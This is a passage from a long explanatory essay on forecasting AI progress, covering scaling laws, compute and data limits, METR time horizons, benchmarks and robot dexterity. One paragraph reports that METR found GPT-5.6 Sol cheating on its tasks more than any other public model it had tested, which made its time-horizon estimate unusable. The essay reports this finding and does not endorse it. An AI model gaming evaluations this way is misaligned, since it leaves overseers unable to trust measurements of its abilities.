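In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that most such leaps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get 0.1% of the answers right. At 80% per token it gets 11%, and at 95% it gets 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer's team found that nearly all the reported leaps on one large collection of tests involved just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

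Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, small models' loss was already improving while their scores were still flat. They thought this did not fully explain the leaps, because leaps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right. But multiple choice has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option above the others. Some leaps remain even under a finer measure, though. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results sometimes fall into two separate groups, one with the ability and one without it.

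Forecasters now try to predict a finer measure than the score itself, then convert it into a score. OpenAI did this for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because it could not estimate a success rate for problems that small models never solve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way around this by giving small models part of the solution. It fits a single formula to the effects of compute and hints, then uses that formula to predict how larger models will perform without hints.

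These methods work only for tests that someone has already written, so they cannot forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Sudden abilities are also a problem for critics who infer from a model's failures that models like it will never succeed. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute.

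### Text, money and electricity

According to Hoffmann's formula with the published constants, limited text accounts for two-thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss. If its developers could not get more text, even an infinitely large model would remove only the other third.

Scaling is close to the limit set by the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about 35 times as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In 2024 Epoch AI put the stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower. Developers can stretch this supply by repeating text, with little loss in performance for the first four or so passes. Even so, the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that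 leading models will have only a quarter of the data they could ideally use in 2028, and only a fifteenth in 2031.

Money and electricity also limit scaling. Halving the reducible loss once more, starting from Grok 4, would take roughly a hundred times its compute, or 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so training would take about 12 million of them four months. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost about $300 billion. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 17 gigawatts, the output of some 17 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do several times as much work per watt, so this is not an absolute barrier. But developers increased compute very quickly during the early 2020s partly because they started from small budgets, and they cannot start from small budgets again.

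### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The laws described so far concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026) states that the Delphi models had no other training. Since late 2024, however, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program checks its answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems in a hard high-school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with each multiplication of its training compute or reasoning time.

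Reinforcement learning also seems to follow scaling laws, but of a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, and *A* is now the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% solves 40% at *C*mid, 56% at ten times that compute and just under 60% at a hundred times. Curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. The researchers also found that some methods that do better with little compute fall behind with a lot, so a developer who relies on short trials may choose the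 wrong one.

Other results are less encouraging. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the S-curve and a rival formula both fitted the observed data almost perfectly, but their forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and varied more in programming and planning. Delphi's pretraining forecast, by comparison, covered a 333-fold increase in compute. The rival formula is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so it must eventually fail, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Most training runs stop too early to show where performance levels off, so nearly all existing measurements fit both formulas, even though their long-range forecasts differ. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in reinforcement learning too,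 but notes that few earlier studies exist.

A ceiling in one of these curves applies to a particular starting model, training method and set of problems, not to machine intelligence in general. A better starting model can raise it.

A model can also solve more problems if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts, but the developer pays for the extra computation every time someone asks a question, whereas it pays for training once. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues let a model attempt each of a set of real software repairs up to 250 times. The share of repairs with at least one correct attempt rose from 16% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The extra attempts are much more useful if a program can pick out a correct one than if a person has to read all 250.

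Synthetic data, meaning training material that models write themselves, depends on checking in the same way. As Transformer explains, a model can write many mathematics problems, and its developers can keep only those whose solutions pass a check. In 2025 Zeyu Qin and colleagues found that synthetic mathematics text also follows a scaling law, though the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. Subjects without an automatic check still need people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. For example, to train models to resist one kind of attack, his company needs skilled attackers to design the tasks, and only a limited number are available to hire. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data have therefore eased the shortage of text most in mathematics and programming,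 as one would expect from Sutton's lesson.

### Why a scaling law does not give a date

A scaling law justifies a conditional forecast that a particular training method, with a given amount of compute and data, will reach roughly a certain loss. The formula does not include time, so to predict a date, a forecaster must also guess how fast the inputs will grow. If compute grows fivefold every year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, but if it doubles every year, it takes nearly seven. The growth rate depends on investors and power companies as much as on anything in machine learning.

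No particular loss corresponds to human-level ability either. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token in ordinary web text, the task on which scaling laws describe a model's loss. The people did worse than even quite small language models, which could do hardly any human jobs.

Scaling laws are an even poorer guide to the runaway claim, because they assume that the training method stays the same. With a fixed method, each further halving of the reducible loss takes about a hundred times as much compute as the last, so returns diminish steeply rather than run away. Machines that did AI research would try to find better methods, and so change the constants in the formula. Training larger models in the same way doesn't measure how quickly machines could do that.

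## Trends in what AI systems can do, and how far they can be extended

A forecaster can predict when AI systems will reach a given capability by plotting the capabilities of past systems against their release dates. The slope reflects the combined effect of bigger budgets, better training methods and whatever else developers changed, so the forecaster does not have to estimate each effect separately. But the slope does not show which of these causes must continue for the trend to continue.

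The best-known plot of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each model by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

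Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits numbers differing by large factors. They then ran each model about eight times on every task, had a program check the results, and fitted a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. If *β* is 1, the odds of success are *h* divided by *t*. A model with a one-hour horizon then has odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, on a 15-minute task, and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

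The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long it can keep working. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The chance of success at a 50% horizon varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

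### From GPT-4 to the end of the scale

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five values below come from those measurements, and the last two come from later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
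| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fitting program had penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. For strong models, this put the 50% crossing at too long a task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

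A bigger problem is that there are too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. None takes longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, and with so few long tasks to constrain it, the steeper curve crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

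In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discards them. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

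It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

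### How long until a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. New employees often become useful after about that long, so a model that could do a month-long task might also be able to learn a job. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. How long that takes depends on which models one uses to estimate the doubling time.

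| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 15 months | July 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have dropped to four months in 2024, and at that rate the answer is 14 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member guesses that horizons on this sort of task will pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. Reaching that from 16 hours in May requires an even faster rate, with a doubling about every 90 days.

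The choice of fitting window therefore moves the date by more than a year. An error in the starting point moves it less. If Mythos Preview's real horizon was 8 hours, the forecast must include one more doubling, which adds three months at the fastest rate and seven at the slowest.

The long window has more data and averages over several changes in how developers train models. The short window reflects current training methods but contains few models. Later results provide a test of the slowest rate, which Kwa and colleagues estimated in early 2025. Starting from o3's two-hour time horizon in April 2025, the projection for May 2026 is about 7 hours if the horizon doubles every 207 days, 18 hours if it doubles every four months, and 41 hours if it doubles every 89 days. METR's measurement of at least 16 hours is evidence against the slowest rate but is consistent with both of the others.

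The fastest rate is also open to doubt. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the recent acceleration may be noise. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings are easier than others. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so the 2024 window includes part of this easier range.

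The horizon nevertheless kept growing fast above 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released less than a year apart, it rose from 1 hour to 12, doubling about every 100 days. METR got a lower figure of 7 hours for Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone, which implies a doubling about every four months. Four months is a reasonable but uncertain central estimate.

### A broader index and an unfamiliar game

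Time horizons cover little besides software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so Epoch AI can continue the same series with harder tests as models max out the old ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

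Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. The two measures are not fully independent, because the rule comes from the same models and both rely mostly on tests that a program can score. A point on the index also has no meaning outside it, so no score marks human-level ability. Companies can compute such indexes for unreleased models too, and METR found that Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

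Both measures could rise just because developers train on more tasks like the ones in the tests. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, is an attempt to avoid this problem. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at the time of release scored 0.50%.

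By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game. This is ARC Prize's figure for like-for-like comparison between models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long game.

Such a rise in six months is evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have practised. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because once a test is public, developers know what kind of problem to prepare for and can train on similar games. The difference of 37 points between harnesses also shows that the score depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. And because scores cannot exceed 100%, the trend cannot be extended past that point.

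### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, argued in 2012 that a singularity cannot happen because every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. If time horizons follow one, they obey

$$H(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where *H* is the horizon at date *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date at which the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to *K*e^(−*rt*₀) times e^(*rt*), which is an ordinary exponential. Early data can fix *r* and the product *K*e^(−*rt*₀), but not *K* and *t*₀ separately. If one doubles the ceiling and moves the midpoint later by one doubling time, the early part of the curve stays the same.

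Suppose the time horizon has a ceiling of 160 hours, or one working month, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 16 hours, the growth rate would be only a tenth lower than at the start. METR's error bars, often a factor of two in each direction, are too wide to reveal such a small slowdown. The measurements so far are therefore compatible with a curve that never reaches a working month.

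METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to report a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

Modis's argument has the same weakness in the other direction, because it includes no estimate of the ceiling. Someone could have made the same argument in 2023, when the best horizon was 3.5 minutes, and the horizon has since grown about 270-fold. A forecaster needs a specific limit. The cost of chips and the shortage of text are better candidates than the shape of the curve, since one can estimate when they will start to matter. The time horizon may also have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do whatever people can do could have an infinite time horizon, in which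 case the horizon's growth would speed up as AI approached that point.

### Half the time is not good enough

Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, and that a graph of tasks that models complete half the time does not address it.

Time horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 4 hours. But the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate in the original study, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, models would complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time about nine months after earlier models completed them half the time.

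Marcus is right that there are no data for 95% or 99%. If *β* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a ten-minute horizon at 99%, but this estimate extrapolates into the part of the curve that fits worst, since models sometimes fail very easy tasks. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks of each length. The share of tasks containing mistakes would have to be far below 1%, because otherwise even a perfect model would seem to fail.

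When a program can check the results, an AI system can make up for some of its unreliability by trying repeatedly, although GPT-5's record suggests that this helps on only some tasks. When a person has to find the mistake, checking may take as long as doing the job.

### Testers, leaks and long tasks

Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans come from a very small and biased sample of people. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR uses only the successful ones. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the most time often gave up. METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half when measured the same way as models. Kwa and colleagues attribute this short horizon to the pay scheme, which rewarded testers for quitting early and moving on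 to another task.

These faults affect the slope less than any single measurement. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even if METR had misjudged all the long ones by a factor of two, the doubling time since 2019 would hardly change. The recent part of the trend is more sensitive to such errors, because only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. If those estimates are too high, METR has overstated the acceleration in 2025.

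Benchmark tasks can also leak into training data. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 happens to be very good at tasks of that type. If so, including or excluding a few of the 228 tasks can change a horizon estimate by hours.

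Most benchmarks become too easy for models within a few years or even months, and developers then replace them with new ones, often choosing problems that current models fail. Scores on these new tests start near zero and tend to rise steeply, whatever the pace of progress elsewhere. METR tried to avoid this by choosing realistic tasks rather than the hardest it could find. Other tests can still give a different growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, they got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspected that the human time estimates for the easiest repairs were too low, which would exaggerate the growth.

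### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, involve no colleagues and have a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Since a program scored even the messiest of these tasks, the finding may not extend to ordinary work.

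How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the job. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems from METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and the models performed as the contractors' times would predict. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to one to three hours of work for an experienced employee.

Companies have begun to publish their AI agents' success rates on in-house work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we set *β* to 1 in METR's formula and use the middle of each range as the task length, the 50% horizon is just under an hour in March and about three hours in October. These horizons are far below the benchmark figure, but they doubled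 every four or five months, much like METR's recent trend. The success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Naam reads the data more pessimistically because he looks at 80% success. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. With a 50% horizon of three hours, the formula would put the 80% horizon at about 45 minutes rather than 16. On real work, then, the length of tasks that models complete half the time seems to have grown faster than their reliability on short tasks has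 improved, which supports Marcus's complaint about reliability.

If the gap stays at a factor of 33, AI performance on real work lags the benchmark by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, extending the benchmark's trend would overstate how fast AI is improving at real work.

The November results suggest that weak judgment is one reason for the gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's employees found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so progress may continue to be slower on work that requires judgment. Time horizons for visual computer use are also 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and tasks in the physical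 world follow a separate trend.

### One year, three years and beyond

From a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the slowest of the three rates leads to about 54 hours after one year, and the fastest to about 280. Models would then succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a person between one and seven weeks of work. The growth has lasted since 2019 through several changes in training methods, so a complete stop within a year would be surprising. A one-year forecast is reasonable as long as it is limited to checkable software work and allows for much shorter horizons elsewhere.

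After three years the same two rates give about 630 hours, which is under four months of work, and 84,000 hours, which is 42 years. A range this wide supports little more than a forecast that models will improve a great deal if the inputs keep growing. The meaning of the larger number is also unclear, because most projects that take people months involve other people, and METR has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges. METR says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

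None of these rates amounts to a singularity, because that would require each doubling to come sooner than the last. Doublings do seem to have become faster since 2024. Machines speeding up their own improvement could explain this, but so could a one-time switch by developers to reinforcement learning, and the series is too short to distinguish the two. Forecasts that assume ever-faster doublings depend heavily on how much faster each one is. METR notes that in one prominent model, changing this assumption alone can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

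A model's measured horizon could become infinite as soon as it matched people at long projects, because a model that handles month-long tasks as well as people do may do almost as well on two-month tasks. An infinite horizon would support the possibility claim for this kind of work, but the model might still make no difference to how quickly its successors improve.

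## Robots and self-driving cars: whether learning progress carries over to the physical world

Nearly all of the tasks behind those trends are done on a computer, so robots test the embodiment argument more directly. If know-how can come only from having a body with needs, then machine learning should fail at work that depends on hands and eyes. Observers can check whether a robot has buttoned a shirt without agreeing on what counts as understanding.

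### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests fairly easily but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This mismatch became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, gives the example of language models that can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

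The mismatch also appears among physical tasks. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that humanoid robots can do backflips while many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. A backflip mainly involves the robot's own body and a flat floor, which engineers can simulate well. Glasses differ in shape, weight and slipperiness, and a robot has to handle all these variations.

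Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years sensing and moving, and those who did it badly tended to die young. Selection refined these abilities until they took no conscious effort, so we underestimate how much processing they require. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it. A machine may need comparatively little computation to do it well.

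A shortage of data would produce much the same pattern. People have written down a great deal of mathematics and almost nothing about how hard to grip a wet glass. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different forecasts. If the main problem is data, companies can pay people to collect it. If physical skills depend on something intricate that evolved and is hard to rediscover, more data may help much less. Perception was half of Moravec's original complaint, and phones now recognise faces and transcribe speech, which is an encouraging precedent for the companies.

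### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that robots will not become dexterous by watching videos of people. Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992 and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

He was responding mainly to two companies, Figure and Tesla. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do chores such as folding a T-shirt, and the company trains its Optimus robot on the recordings. Brooks's argument against this runs:

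1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already worked out how to capture the information that matters and put it in a suitable form.
2. Human dexterity depends on touch.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, and video leaves it out.
4. So training on video will not produce human-like dexterity.

To support the first premise, he points out that speech programs usually receive sound already cut into short overlapping frames and split into frequency bands, using methods that came from telephone engineering. For the second, he cites research from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one of the laboratory's videos, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she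 fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Brooks credits much of the success in image recognition to convolutional networks, whose design imitates part of the visual system. Since 2020, networks with much less of this built-in structure have matched their results when trained on more images.

The match experiment shows what happens to someone who learned with touch and suddenly loses it. A system that never had touch might learn to rely on something else, and even the woman with numb fingers eventually lit the match. A reader of the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she could not do many manual jobs, such as reaching into a bag's inner pocket, recognising an object by feel and pulling it out. This is a much better example than the match,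 because a camera outside the bag records nothing useful. When the contact is in view, video may contain indirect evidence of force, such as a sponge bending or a cup starting to slip, just as text does about colour.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, had proposed a suitable test made up of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do. He tried to pick tasks that current methods could not do, and in IEEE Spectrum he grouped them into doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. Brooks cited the tasks as examples of skills that humanoid robots lack.

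Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest model on several of Holson's tasks and published the results that December. Holson had expected that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would require force feedback, and that handling keys and turning socks inside out would require hands with many fingers. In Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong, because the company's robots did these tasks with only cameras and pincer grippers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

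These results count against Brooks's second premise, at least for tasks a camera can see. They don't cleanly test his conclusion about video, because the company trains largely on movements people make by steering a robot. Physical Intelligence has separately reported that its models can learn robot tasks from human video once their initial training covers enough different scenes, tasks and types of robot.

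### How Brooks's predictions stand

Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018. In mid-2026 he reviewed the remaining ones in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Each prediction gives a year before which he thought something would not happen, and the last column gives his assessment.

| Prediction | Not before | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | No demonstration |
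| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo on course for ten in 2026 |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |
| Robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Still open |

Predictions that something won't happen before a given date are easy to get right in a slow-moving field. But many readers in 2018 thought Brooks's dates were too pessimistic, and he now thinks they were too optimistic.

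In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This is harder to check than his earlier predictions because he adds that dexterity might improve markedly by then and still be pathetic. So far he has been right about products, but how soon robots completed Holson's tasks suggests that laboratory demonstrations can arrive much sooner than sceptics expect.

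### What more robot data buys

The main reply to Brooks comes from studies in which robots improve predictably with more varied experience. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The robots' performance with new objects in new rooms improved roughly as a power law in the number of objects and rooms in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. On two tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time with new objects in new places.

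Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that a model trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with other data, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen. By the company's measurements, it did about as well there as a model trained on the test homes. Google claimed the same year that its Gemini Robotics model more than doubled the performance of earlier models on a test of generalisation.

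The largest claims come from a start-up. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), the company says that it trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, and that error on a task then followed

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}.$$

Here *L* is the error in predicting the next movement in recordings of the task, *D* is the number of recorded movements in the initial training data, and *D*c and *α* are fitted constants. If *α* were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the error. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while larger ones kept improving.

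Unlike Hoffmann's formula for language models, this one leaves out the error that would remain however much data the model had. Some error must remain, because two people fold the same shirt differently, and a model can't always predict which movements a person will make. Predicting movements accurately doesn't guarantee completing a task, though Generalist AI says that more training data also raised success rates on real robots, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching.

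Its next model, described in Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (April 2026), used over 500,000 hours. People wearing cheap recording devices supplied all of the initial training data, and each task then needed about one hour of data from a robot. The company reports average success of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% without the initial training. Those averages match exactly three tasks:

| Task | No initial training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
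|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist AI acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach a 99% success rate, and that some jobs would need a higher one. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at 99% it would fold about 300 an hour without pausing and spoil about three. A factory could accept that error rate, but a family would not accept a robot that dropped one plate in a hundred.

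Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) bears on the objection that machines need far more examples than people. With a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's memory and no further training, the robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and zips. Brief training on five minutes of data raised this to 83%. After training on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot also used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in, which none of the demonstrations showed.

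People also need years of handling things before they can learn a new task quickly. The robots' half a million hours of experience is about 30 times the 16,000 hours that Yann LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. A four-year-old can do much more with their hands than these robots can, but the 30-fold gap in experience is far smaller than the 270,000-fold gap in words.

Generalist AI's data falls between the two sides of the dispute with Brooks. Some of it comes from people using hand-held grippers, who can feel through the tool how hard they are pressing, so their movements reflect touch even if the recording does not capture it. But the grippers are only pincers, and none of these results shows a robot with five fingers handling several small objects at once, the sort of dexterity Brooks has in mind.

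Most of these figures come from companies that chose the tasks and measured the results themselves, and outside tests have found weaker performance. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory. Over more than 300 trials, it got a little over 40% of the way through a task on average. In its review of robots in 2026, Epoch AI found that most demonstrations involve a robot fine-tuned for a specific task in a specific setting, and warned against assuming that the skill transfers unless the developer shows it. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though Epoch AI considers this a smaller problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

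Skill with language doesn't turn directly into skill with objects either. When Anthropic had language models control robot arms at a low level, newer models were better at reaching and grasping, but the models completed the whole task at most 5.5% of the time. They did better when they could hand the movements to a separate model trained on robot data. Progress in language models may therefore help robots plan, but people still have to collect physical data to train the robots' movements.

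### The same measure in nine fields

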